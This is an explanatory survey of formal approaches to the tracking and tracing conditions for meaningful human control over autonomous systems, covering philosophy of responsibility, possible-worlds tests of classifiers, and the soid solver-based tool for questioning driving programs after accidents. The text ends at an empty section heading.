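# Formal Models of Tracking and Tracing: Logic, Causal Models and Control Systems for Meaningful Human Control

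## What tracking and tracing require

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an autonomous system that keeps humans properly responsible for what the system does. An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a weapon that picks its own targets, is a machine that pursues a task with little further human input once it is switched on. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the relevant facts. The *tracing* condition requires an outcome to lead back to at least one human who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Engineers, logicians and computer scientists have since tried to express these conditions,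 or closely related ones, mathematically.

### The weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arms control. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the phrase to Article 36, a British non-profit that works against weapons it considers unacceptable. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats meeting in Geneva, starts with a weapon the group expected no state to defend, one that roams at will and kills people without reporting back to anyone. It then points out that adding a person does not by itself solve the problem, because someone who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information, does not exercise meaningful control. Roff and Moyes's briefing *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence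 and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) builds on the same two premises.

Article 36 also described a weapon that armies already had, the sensor-fused munition. A commander chooses a target area and launches the munition, which strikes the first object whose heat signature matches a combat vehicle's engine. That object could be a tractor or a school bus. Any control the commander has comes from keeping the area small and the time short, so that she can know what else is there.

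Diplomats liked the phrase, but UNIDIR observed that nobody had defined it precisely and that people disagreed even about whether the control should be over individual attacks, whole weapon systems, or certain functions of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve meaningful human control. Three days later, a conference in Geneva extended its discussions to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

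Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a theory that designers could use, and they began with the problems with simply keeping a human "in the loop". A person in the loop may be unable to influence the morally most important parts of a causal chain, or may lack the information and options to do anything useful. Even someone whose deliberate action makes a substantial difference may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do. Some forms of legal liability require only simple causal control, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A rule that assigns responsibility to a person who has none of these would be unfair, and courts would struggle to enforce it. A *responsibility gap* occurs when there is a harmful outcome and no agent meets the conditions of responsibility.

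### Guidance control

The two philosophers turned to the literature on free will for an idea of control that involves more than causing things to happen. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that moral responsibility for an action requires *guidance control* over it. *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer, 2006) says that an agent has guidance control of an action when it issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The agent need not have had real access to an alternative, so the account is compatible with every action having prior causes. That makes it a convenient starting point for machines, because handing a decision to a machine does not rule out responsibility for it, as it would if responsibility rested on a special human power to escape causation.

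The "mechanism" is the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit. It is reasons-responsive if it enables the agent to recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and to act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. "Moderately" marks a degree of this capacity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a man with agoraphobia who sees someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He accepts that he ought to help, but his phobia keeps him indoors.

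Ownership is a separate requirement. An agent makes a mechanism her own by *taking responsibility* for it, which for Fischer means acquiring certain beliefs, typically through moral education. She comes to see that her choices and movements affect the world, and that others may fairly praise, blame or resent her for them. These beliefs must also rest on her evidence in an appropriate way. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows she has relied on a random device, and she cannot blame the coin for the result. A victim of brainwashing has grounds to disown the process she acts from, even if it responds well to reasons.

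### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend Fischer and Ravizza's mechanism beyond a single person's mind to include the operators, software and devices through which a human decision is carried out. Reasons-responsiveness then becomes tracking, which requires a decision-making system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of technology separate a human being from the final effect. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have varied with the facts.

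Tracking requires the system to register morally relevant facts, such as whether children are near a target, and to change its behaviour when the relevant humans' reasons change. A machine that fails at this may still be very efficient. Humans would then control it causally, roughly as the man with agoraphobia causes himself to stay at home.

The responsiveness required depends on the setting. A care robot should arguably respond more readily to a user's distress than a service robot in a shop. An automated car must follow traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but it can be under meaningful human control without being able to apply the laws of war. Designers can also change the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that cannot handle cyclists safely might remain under meaningful human control if automated vehicles have their own lanes.

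The definition requires the system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. Designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers all qualify, so a car that does not respond to its driver's reasons can sometimes still satisfy the condition. Tracking also does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what she wants, even though her reasons are wrong, and she is clearly culpable. They consider meaningful human control necessary for a good system but not sufficient.

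This verdict is a little hard to reconcile with the word "relevant", which they treat elsewhere as a normative part of the definition, meaning that someone must decide which norms a system should follow before anyone can say whether it tracks. If the reasons of whoever deploys the weapon are automatically relevant, little is left to decide, but if only good reasons are relevant, the unlawful attack should fail the test. Philosophers still dispute which reasons count, and anyone who formalizes tracking has to choose an answer, at least for the case at hand.

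### Tracing

The standard example of tracing is a drunk driver. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are so poor. Dan may have lacked the control that responsibility requires when the accident happened, but he is still responsible because he had control earlier over whether to get drunk. For this to hold, he must also have known at that earlier time, or been in a position where we could expect him to know, that drinking might well lead to driving drunk and hitting someone. If another person had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

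In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argued that many apparently good cases for tracing fail the second requirement because they violate the knowledge condition on responsibility. One of his examples is Jeff, who at fifteen trains himself to be a jerk because he thinks girls like jerks. As a middle-aged manager, he lays off a group of long-time employees rudely and callously, without reflecting on it. He seems responsible, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that whether he could have foreseen the outcome depends on how finely we describe it. Jeff could not have foreseen firing those people on that day, but he could have foreseen treating some people badly at some point, and they think that is enough. The reply seems right for Jeff, but anyone building a formal model must still choose whether the outcome variable stands for a particular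 crash or for a more general kind of crash.

In Fischer and Tognazzini's hands tracing is an addition to the conditions of control and knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give it a different place and recast the ownership condition itself as tracing. At least one human involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet two requirements:

- this person understands, or is in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of its use;
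- the same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of what the system does and the role they occupy.

"In a position to understand" is weaker than "understands", and the difference matters a lot when writing the condition in a logic of knowledge.

Dan's case involves one person at two times, but accidents with autonomous systems usually involve several people and at least one machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency the default is to defer to the system, though the pilot can override it. He has a duty to check beforehand that this arrangement will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but did not, and is then locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility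 traces back to that omission. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he did his part and one of them failed, responsibility traces back to them or to the designers. Designers are obliged not to make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, notes that only some of the many agents involved have to satisfy the conditions. However, the two requirements cannot be split between people. Suppose the programmers know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Between them they have all the necessary understanding, but no individual has both parts of it, so there is a responsibility gap even though nobody had bad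 intentions. For this reason the two philosophers see training and licensing as part of the design task. Tracing is supposed to ensure that someone can and will act to prevent harm, not only that someone can be blamed afterwards.

### A car behind a cyclist

Several formal studies of tracking use the same traffic scene. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) adapts it from a video of a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta software. The car comes up behind a cyclist on a fairly narrow two-way road. A double solid line makes it illegal to cross into the opposite lane, which is visibly empty. The car stays behind the cyclist for a long time.

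Obeying the law is a reason to wait. The time lost and the discomfort of a cyclist with a car close behind for minutes are reasons to overtake, and human drivers may well do so when it is safe. If the relevant reasons are the legislature's, the car tracks them by waiting, but if the passenger's or the cyclist's reasons matter too, waiting may be a failure to respond. Because nobody gets hurt, the scene is more useful for thinking about tracking than about tracing. It would raise a tracing question if the car pulled out and hit an oncoming vehicle, and investigators asked who knew that the software would cross a solid line.

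### Three formal languages

A *feedback control loop* repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Suppose the car should keep 10 metres behind the cyclist. A simple rule sets its speed, in metres per second, to

car speed = cyclist's speed + 0.5 × (gap − 10).

The car drives 1 metre per second faster than the cyclist when the gap is 12 metres, 1 metre per second slower when it is 8 metres, and at the same speed when it is 10 metres. Human reasons can affect the car's behaviour through the target gap. For example, an engineer who worries about the cyclist's comfort can change the target from 10 metres to 15. The equation includes the new target but doesn't represent the engineer's reason for choosing it.

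A *structural causal model* is a set of variables and equations that says how each variable depends on others and what changes when one is set by hand. Let S = 1 if the line is solid, T = 1 if there is oncoming traffic, P = 1 if the designers permit the car to cross solid lines, and O = 1 if the car overtakes. One possible equation is

O = (1 − T) × max(1 − S, P).

The car overtakes if the opposite lane is empty and either the line is broken or the designers have given permission. In the cyclist scene S = 1, T = 0 and P = 0, so O = 0. If we set P to 1 and leave S and T unchanged, O becomes 1, so the car would have overtaken if the designers had permitted it. This is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened under other conditions. Setting a variable directly overrides whatever normally determines it, so the calculation isolates the effect of that one change.

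*Modal logic* adds operators to ordinary logic so that formulas can describe more than how things actually are now. Many of these operators refer to *possible worlds*, complete ways things could have been. In epistemic logic, the formula K p, for a given agent, means that the agent knows p. It is true when p holds in every world that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Suppose the cyclist's road has a bend, and let p be "the opposite lane is empty". The lane is empty, but the driver cannot see around the bend, so she cannot rule out a world in which a lorry is there. K p is therefore false even though p is true. Temporal logic has operators for sequences of events. If c is "the car is across the line", G(c → p) means that at every moment, if the car is across the line, the opposite lane is empty. Counterfactuals can also be interpreted using possible worlds, by comparing the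 actual world with similar ones in which something was different.

### Definition, check and measurement

A formal version of tracking or tracing might do any of three jobs. The first is to make the definition precise by replacing words such as "relevant" and "sufficient" with terms that two readers would apply in the same way. This can be useful even if nobody runs the formula on a computer, because writing it reveals choices that are easy to miss in prose, such as whether someone must understand a system or only be in a position to understand it.

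An engineer may want a more practical check that she can run before deployment. She could use a model of the car to test whether G(c → p) holds on every possible run, or whether the car would still have waited if the line had been broken. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, which seems to call for checks of this kind. The results depend on the model's accuracy, though, and a model of a road leaves out most of what can happen on a real road.

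Measurement differs in that it yields a quantity researchers can compare across systems or situations. Suryana and colleagues compare the decisions an AI model makes with and without a list of human reasons in its instructions. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines data on how people behave in partially automated cars with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had. From such numbers, researchers may be able to tell that one system responds to reasons more than another, but not how much responsiveness is enough for control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that, in practice, people may need to set a reasonable threshold for the purpose at hand.

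## The possible-worlds test of responsiveness to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with an image classifier, a program that learns from labelled photographs to tell wolves from huskies. It does well on new pictures, but only because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood on snow and the huskies did not. It has learned to detect snow, and would label a husky on snow a wolf. This cannot be seen from its good score, so to find out what the program responds to, one has to ask what it would have done with different pictures.

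The example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier labelled an animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The researchers then showed ten of these predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but a husky on snow was labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow was labelled a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned the background as a possible factor. After the students saw which parts of each image had contributed to the prediction, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the background.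 The sample is small, but the students had relevant training and had seen both kinds of mistake from the start.

### Nozick's conditions

Nozick wanted to separate knowledge from beliefs that are true by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. She goes to make coffee, comes back, sees Federer serving a match point and switches off the television, satisfied that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final between the same two players. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she would have believed the same thing if he had lost, so she does not know that he won.

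For Nozick, a person knows p if p is true, she believes it, and two subjunctive conditions hold:

- if p were false, she would not believe it (¬p □→ ¬Bp);
- if p were true, she would believe it (p □→ Bp).

Here B means "she believes that" and □→ stands for "if it were the case that …, then it would be the case that …". The ordinary "if … then" of logic is too weak because it is true whenever its first half is false. When children are near a target, "if there are no children, the sensor reports none" is true in that sense even of a sensor that reports children everywhere. On the reading in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Explanations*, the subjunctive version is true if the sensor reports no children in the close possible worlds where there are none.

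The 2018 account applies these conditions to a method or system that an agent uses to find out whether p. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the term *dual-tracking relation* for the combination of these conditions with responsiveness to the agent's moral reasons.

A system can respond to the facts without responding to people's reasons. Suppose rangers use the wolf classifier to control a gate that keeps wolves away from sheep. With the snow detector, the gate lets in some wolves and shuts out some huskies, so it fails to respond to the facts and, as a result, to the rangers' reasons. With a perfect classifier, the gate responds correctly to the facts about wolves. But if the rangers decide that injured wolves may pass through to a shelter, and the gate has no way to register that decision, it no longer responds to their reasons.

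### Four kinds of picture

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the classifier to be right "in a great variety of possible worlds", with snow and with green vegetation. Some invented numbers show why that matters. Take 100 wolves and 100 huskies, with 95% of the wolves on snow and 95% of the huskies on grass. The snow detector then performs as follows:

| Animal | On snow | On grass |
|---|---|---|
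| Wolf | 95 pictures, all correct | 5 pictures, all wrong |
| Husky | 5 pictures, all wrong | 95 pictures, all correct |

The snow detector gets 190 of the 200 pictures right, or 95%, but it is always wrong about a husky on snow. A second classifier responds to the animal itself and is right 90% of the time in each of the four cells. Anyone who chose by overall accuracy would pick the snow detector.

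Let q be the share of each species on its usual background. The snow detector's score is q. It falls to 50% if half of each species is on snow, and to 10% if 90% of the huskies are on snow and 90% of the wolves are in green forest. The clumsier classifier scores 90% whatever q is.

Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. They trained a program to separate online messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, using a collection in which headers and authors' names often reveal the topic. On test messages from the same collection, the program was right 94.0% of the time, compared with 88.6% for a version trained without many of those clues. On web pages about the same two subjects, the original program was right 57.3% of the time and the second version 69.0%.

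### Which worlds count

Whether the snow detector meets Nozick's conditions depends on which worlds are close. Given a picture of a wolf on snow, we can ask what the program would have answered if the animal had been a husky. If we change only the animal and keep the snow, the program gives the wrong answer. But huskies in the example are usually on grass, so one might argue that a husky would probably have been on grass, in which case the program gives the right answer. According to *When Sensitivity Conflicts With Closure*, Nozick noted that his account still needed a semantics for these conditionals and rules for describing the method.

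The philosopher Jerome Gellman objects that the right habits and laws of nature can guarantee similarities between our world and the close ones, which makes the conditions too easy to meet. The snow detector illustrates this. If wolves never left the snow and a strictly enforced law kept huskies off it, no close world would contain a husky on snow or a wolf on grass. The snow detector would then meet both conditions without responding to anything about wolves.

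Requiring a great variety of worlds helps because it brings in pictures that the customs of one place exclude. But this requirement conflicts somewhat with giving automated vehicles their own lanes, which works by removing situations where the car meets a cyclist.

This dependence on surroundings would be odd in the theory of free will. Cyr and Tognazzini, in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, find it plausible that a person's decision-making capacities do not depend on what is happening across town. Meaningful human control is different because the "system" includes the traffic environment and its laws as well as the car, as Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. The best reading is probably that the variety must cover whatever could happen where people actually use the system, including a cyclist straying into the wrong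 lane.

Testers must also know the right answer in each world. That is easy with wolves, but Kozlovski argues that the balance of reasons does not always favour a single option. For the car behind the cyclist, waiting and overtaking might both be defensible. A test could then require only that the car choose a defensible option and abandon it when the reasons clearly count against it.

### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

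Fischer and Ravizza also use possible worlds, but they require much less than a correct response in every world. They hold fixed the kind of mechanism that led to the action and consider worlds in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise.

- The mechanism is *strongly* responsive if, given sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise the reason, choose accordingly and act on it.
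- It is *weakly* responsive if this happens in at least one possible world.
- It is *moderately* responsive if the agent recognises sufficient reasons, some of them moral, across worlds that form an understandable pattern, and acts on such a reason in at least one of those worlds.

Strong responsiveness is too strict a test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* explains. People who knowingly do wrong act against sufficient reasons, so they would fail the test and escape responsibility because of their own wrongdoing. Weak responsiveness is too lenient, since an agent with an insane pattern of sensitivity to reasons could pass.

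The moderate version separates *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, from *reactivity*, the capacity to act on them. In the encyclopedia's example, Matilda is greatly enjoying a dance when she hears that her mother is seriously hurt. She admits that she ought to go and help, but keeps waltzing. She is receptive to this reason but does not react to it. She can still be responsible if she recognises a sane range of reasons and would stop for some of them, such as a large enough bribe.

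Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, show why an agent's pattern of recognising reasons has to make sense. In their example, someone buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. There is a possible world in which she recognises that the ticket is too expensive, but whatever produces her decisions does not respond to price in any ordinary way. She is not responsible for the purchase unless some explanation makes sense of the pattern. Fischer and Ravizza imagine interviewing the agent afterwards to find out whether there is one.

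They also want the pattern to have some grounding in reality, which is important for the snow detector. An interviewer could easily understand the detector's pattern, in which snow means "wolf" and no snow means "husky", but it depends on the wrong feature of the picture.

### Objections to weak reactivity

Moderate responsiveness requires a pattern of recognising reasons across possible worlds, but only one world in which the agent acts on a sufficient reason. Fischer and Ravizza justify the difference by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason can react to any. As Cyr and Tognazzini explain, a person may have blind spots in recognising reasons, and might see that breaking a promise counts against an action but not that causing pain does. The power to act on a recognised reason is supposed to have no such gaps.

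Addiction is a difficulty for weak reactivity. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Brown, who is addicted to a very pleasurable drug called Plezu. If Brown would refuse the drug in even one extreme scenario, weak reactivity seems to make him responsible whenever he takes it. Fischer and Ravizza reply that if he refuses only because a very strong reason gives him much more energy or focus, a different mechanism is operating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael McKenna objects that nothing supports this reading over the simpler view that the same mechanism reacts only to strong reasons. Fischer later suggested tentatively that such an addict might be responsible but not blameworthy.

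McKenna and Paul Russell raise another problem. If determinism is true, an agent who ignores a moral reason also ignores it in the nearest world where that same reason is present. So the evidence that she can react to reasons comes from cases involving other reasons, although people blame her for ignoring this one.

Todd and Tognazzini object to the receptivity condition. Their character Tony slaps someone to amuse a friend. He recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot recognise this victim's pain as one. Moderate responsiveness doesn't require perfect receptivity, so Tony seems to qualify even though he could not have recognised the reason against this slap. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that his pattern of recognising reasons is too odd to be understandable, but then he would not be responsible for slapping anyone else either.

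Todd and Tognazzini add the condition that there must be a world in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present and the agent recognises it. They prefer this to assuming that someone who recognises one reason of a given type, such as pain, can recognise them all. Under that assumption, Tony could still be blind to the whole type.

The claim about reactivity may not be essential to the theory. In *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010), Fischer says he could give it up if necessary and keep his major conclusions.

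### Learned systems

Todd and Tognazzini's extra condition rules out the snow detector, because the detector would misclassify every picture of a husky on snow. But this is a failure of recognition, so it does not refute the premise about reactivity. The classifier only outputs a label and has no later step at which it acts on what it has recognised.

A system that also acts is a better test case. A car might have one neural network that detects pedestrians and another, trained on recordings of human drivers, that operates the brakes. The detector finds pedestrians wherever they are, but in the recordings they appear only at crossings. The car might then brake for someone at a crossing but not for someone halfway along the street, although the detector registered both. A single successful stop would not show that the car can stop for pedestrians in general, because training fits the controller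 to examples and does not guarantee that its behavior in one situation will carry over to another.

So the premise that reactivity is all of a piece can fail for learned systems, though it holds for some machines. If an engineer writes the rule "brake for any detected person in the car's path" and the software implements it correctly, the premise holds for that class of reasons. In a network that maps camera images directly to steering commands, it may be hard even to tell whether a failure was in recognition or in reaction.

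For learned systems, it seems safer to require an understandable pattern of correct behaviour as well as of recognising reasons. Engineers can look for exceptions to the pattern with a logic solver if they have the program's code, or by varying the reasons in a language model's prompt. This requirement moves the standard for machines closer to strong responsiveness. The main objection to strong responsiveness was that it excuses people who knowingly do wrong, which doesn't matter here if nobody proposes to blame the machine. Requiring perfection would still be a mistake, because every malfunction would then count as a loss of human control.

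The objection would return if the machine were itself a responsible agent. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that a moral agent must be intentional, autonomous and responsive to moral reasons, but need not be conscious, so a machine could qualify. A common reply is that a designed machine is like a manipulated person, whose reasons come from somebody else. Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition is partly meant to deal with such manipulation. Under meaningful human control, however, the machine is supposed to follow other people's reasons while those people remain responsible.

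### The mechanism after an update

All these tests hold the mechanism fixed, so their results depend on what counts as the mechanism. Fischer uses the term to mean roughly the "way" in which an action comes about, and he relies on intuitions about clear cases of the same or a different mechanism. He describes a driver who turns right in a car whose steering, unknown to him, would have taken it right whichever way he turned the wheel. The driver has guidance control of the car because he steered it right in the normal way. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count devices as part of the mechanism. If the mechanism includes the steering, it could not have responded to a reason to turn left, so tracking seems to fail even though the driver has guidance control in Fischer's sense.

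This problem arises in practice when a car's software is updated. If the mechanism is defined as one exact version of the program, every update creates a new mechanism and earlier test results no longer apply. If it is defined as "the company's driving software", those results still apply even after an update that changes how the car treats cyclists.

Ishtiyaque Haji's more specific version of the theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds fixed the desire that leads to the action, what gives that desire its strength, and the agent's scheme of values. By analogy, two versions of a program might be the same mechanism if they have the same objectives and weigh reasons in the same way. That would work for a corrected map, but a retrained network can keep its objective and still acquire new blind spots. A cruder but probably better rule is to repeat the tests after any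 change that might affect the results.

Brown's case also suggests that it would be better to define what counts as part of the mechanism before testing it. Otherwise, after a crash, a manufacturer could claim that a backup mode was driving and that this was a different mechanism from the one that passed the test.

### Setting the threshold

A learned classifier is rarely right every time, so "would not classify it as a wolf" has to be restated as a probability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept probabilistic systems but do not say how reliable they must be. In the invented example, the snow detector passes if it must be 90% accurate across all the pictures, but fails if it must be 90% accurate in each cell. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to decide what to average over as well as how high to set it.

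Testing rare cases also takes a lot of data. A regulator might want 95% confidence that the error rate for huskies on snow is below 1%. Even if the classifier makes no mistakes, this takes 299 independent pictures of huskies on snow, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Only 2.5% of the pictures in the example show a husky on snow, so testers would need about 12,000 ordinary pictures to find that many, unless they staged them.

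The 2018 account does not say who should set the threshold. A manufacturer that chose both the test pictures and the pass mark could approve the snow detector in good faith because of its 95% score. Cyclists and pedestrians are among the people most exposed to rare failures in cars, and they have no part in that choice. That is a good reason to give the decision to a public body, although that body would probably depend on the manufacturer for much of the evidence.

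## Questioning a driving program with a logic solver

A classifier that gets 299 pictures right may still get the next one wrong, but someone who has a program's code can sometimes prove what it will do across a whole range of inputs. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) present a tool for this, called soid, in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*. It answers questions about what a decision-making program did, might have done or would have done. They designed it for courts, review boards and other investigators working after an accident.

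When human drivers crash, lawyers question them to find out what they knew and intended. An investigator can ask the same questions about a driving program by translating it into logic and using a solver to answer them.

### From code and logs to a formula

soid needs the program's code and its logs, which record what the car perceived. A much simplified program for the car behind the cyclist shows how the method works:

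- If the opposite lane is clear for less than 150 metres, wait.
- Otherwise, if the line is solid, wait.
- Otherwise, overtake.

Suppose the car waited, and its log shows 200 metres of clear lane and a solid line. If d is the clear distance and S = 1 again means a solid line, the logged facts become the formula

d = 200 ∧ S = 1,

where ∧ means "and".

The next step is *symbolic execution*, which means running the program on symbols that stand for any permitted value instead of on particular numbers. At each "if", the software checks which branches are possible, follows each one separately and records the conditions that lead there. This program has three paths. With O = 1 for overtaking, O = 0 for waiting and ∨ for "or", they combine into one formula:

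(d < 150 ∧ O = 0) ∨ (d ≥ 150 ∧ S = 1 ∧ O = 0) ∨ (d ≥ 150 ∧ S = 0 ∧ O = 1).

A real program can have too many paths to list, so soid follows only those that the scenes in question can reach, and only up to a set number of steps.

The last step uses an *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver*, which decides whether any values make a formula true, even if the formula contains arithmetic. Judson and colleagues used the solver Z3 and represented numbers with the limited precision of a real computer, so the answers account for rounding in the actual code. If the question is what the car did, only the second path fits the logged values, so the answer is that it waited.

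### Might and would

To ask a counterfactual question, the investigator edits the facts. Changing S = 1 to S = 0 describes the same scene with a broken line, and in that scene the program overtakes. Loosening a fact describes a whole family of scenes. For example,

S = 0 ∧ 100 ≤ d ≤ 300

covers every clear distance from 100 to 300 metres on a road with a broken line. soid always leaves the actual scene out of the family, so that what really happened cannot settle a question about the alternatives.

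"Might the car have overtaken?" is an existential claim, which is true if the car overtakes in at least one scene in the family. The solver searches for values that satisfy the family's formula, the program's formula and O = 1 together, such as d = 200. "Would the car have overtaken?" is a universal claim, which is true only if the car overtakes in every scene. Here the solver searches for an exception and finds one at d = 120, so the answer is no. If there were no exception, the solver would have proved the claim for every distance in the range, which no number of test drives could do. soid reports the example or exception it finds, so the investigator has a concrete scene to examine.

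"Might" and "would" questions resemble weak and strong responsiveness, respectively. A single odd scene is enough to make the answer to a "might" question yes, so an investigator who wants to know whether a car reliably stops for pedestrians should ask a "would" question.

Judson and colleagues considered adding a numerical measure of similarity to settle which scenes are close enough to count, but thought it might be extremely difficult to define one for complex physical and social systems. They leave the choice to the investigator, who can change the scene at the critical moment even if no earlier events could have led to the new scene. Because the surroundings stay fixed while the program decides, soid can establish whether the car would have tried to overtake, but not whether it would have hit anything.

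The investigator also directs the inquiry. She picks a moment in the log, a family of scenes and a behaviour to ask about, adds the answer to a list of proven facts, and uses it to choose the next question. She decides when to stop and what the facts imply about responsibility. This is much like the interview that Fischer and Ravizza imagined. She needs to know what the program's inputs and outputs mean, but she does not need to read its code. The researchers also built a graphical interface in which she can drag cars around the scene.

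### Three cars at an intersection

In the main example, an autonomous car reaches an intersection where another car has the right of way and is signalling a right turn. The autonomous car drives into the intersection, the other car goes straight on, and they collide. The autonomous car is at fault because it did not have the right of way, but its action fits three different descriptions. A reasonable car might have relied on the signal, as human drivers commonly do. An impatient car might have gone ahead regardless of the risk. A pathological car might have been looking for a chance to crash, perhaps for insurance fraud.

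Judson and colleagues propose two questions to tell them apart:

| Car | Could a different turn signal have led it to stay put? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

The reasonable car went because of the signal, so a different signal could have stopped it. It has no reason to wait when it arrives first. The impatient car goes in either case. The pathological car also goes whatever the signal, but it gives up its turn to lure the other driver out in front of it.

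Judson and colleagues point out that a court cannot replay a person's thoughts, so it has to judge whether the facts are consistent with purposeful behaviour. They apply the same standard to programs, which doesn't require a program to have a mind. The responsibility stays with a "controller", such as the programmer, vendor or owner.

To test this, the researchers trained three versions of a car in a driving simulator. All three used the same C code, but different rewards shaped each one's decisions. The "standard" car lost many points for crashing, gained points for speed, and lost none for going out of turn if it was safe. The "impatient" car earned 2,000 points for finishing and lost none for a collision. The "pathological" car earned 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing.

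soid gave each car a different pattern of answers, though the queries in the benchmark are not quite the two questions in the table. The first was whether the car would ever stay put if the other car's signal could be anything. The second allowed any signal and also let the other car's position vary, from 1.0 to 1.5 on one axis instead of the logged 1.376. The answers were (yes, yes) for the standard car, (no, no) for the impatient one and (no, yes) for the pathological one. The standard car's second "yes" follows from its first, because the second family contains the first. The pathological car's second answer establishes that it holds back in at least one position, which is consistent with baiting but doesn't prove it.

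They also describe a crash scenario involving more than one machine, though they do not run it. A pedestrian crosses against the signal, hidden from an autonomous car by a truck. An automated intersection manager mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car's own sensors identify the pedestrian correctly, but too late. If the car braked because of the warning and would have braked harder for a warning about a pedestrian, the intersection manager bears much of the blame. If the car ignored the warning and would have ignored a correct one too, the car is the machine at fault.

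### Running times and limits

Judson and colleagues timed each query ten times on a workstation and averaged the results:

| Question | Program paths | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| What the car did | 1 | About 4 seconds |
| Any turn signal | 3 | About 8 seconds |
| Any turn signal, with a third car outside the intersection | 3 | 16 to 17 seconds |
| Any turn signal and a range of positions | 19 | 139 to 280 seconds |

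The third car did not affect the decision or add any paths for soid to explore, but the time doubled. Letting one position vary took much more computation. A real traffic scene has many quantities that could vary, so questions about broad families of scenes could quickly become impractical.

The researchers report that universal and existential questions took almost the same time. This is true of the smaller families, but for the pathological car with a range of positions, "always move?" took 166 seconds and "ever not move?" took 280, though they are logically the same question.

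soid has other limits. It assumes that the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same decision. It also assumes that the code and logs are the ones from the actual crash, though a manufacturer with something to hide might supply others. Most importantly, the 2023 version does not handle deep neural networks, so an investigator could not use it on a car whose driving decisions come from a large network. Judson and colleagues hoped to support these networks by adding solvers made for them.

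*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also has a chapter on examining an agent's software after an incident to find out what the agent intended. The chapter defines intention narrowly, as the state of the world that the agent plans towards. It represents uncertainty as probabilistic behaviour, which suits machine-learned agents better than soid's assumption of determinism. It argues that manufacturers should answer to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when the harm is negligent or accidental.

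### A fault outside the model

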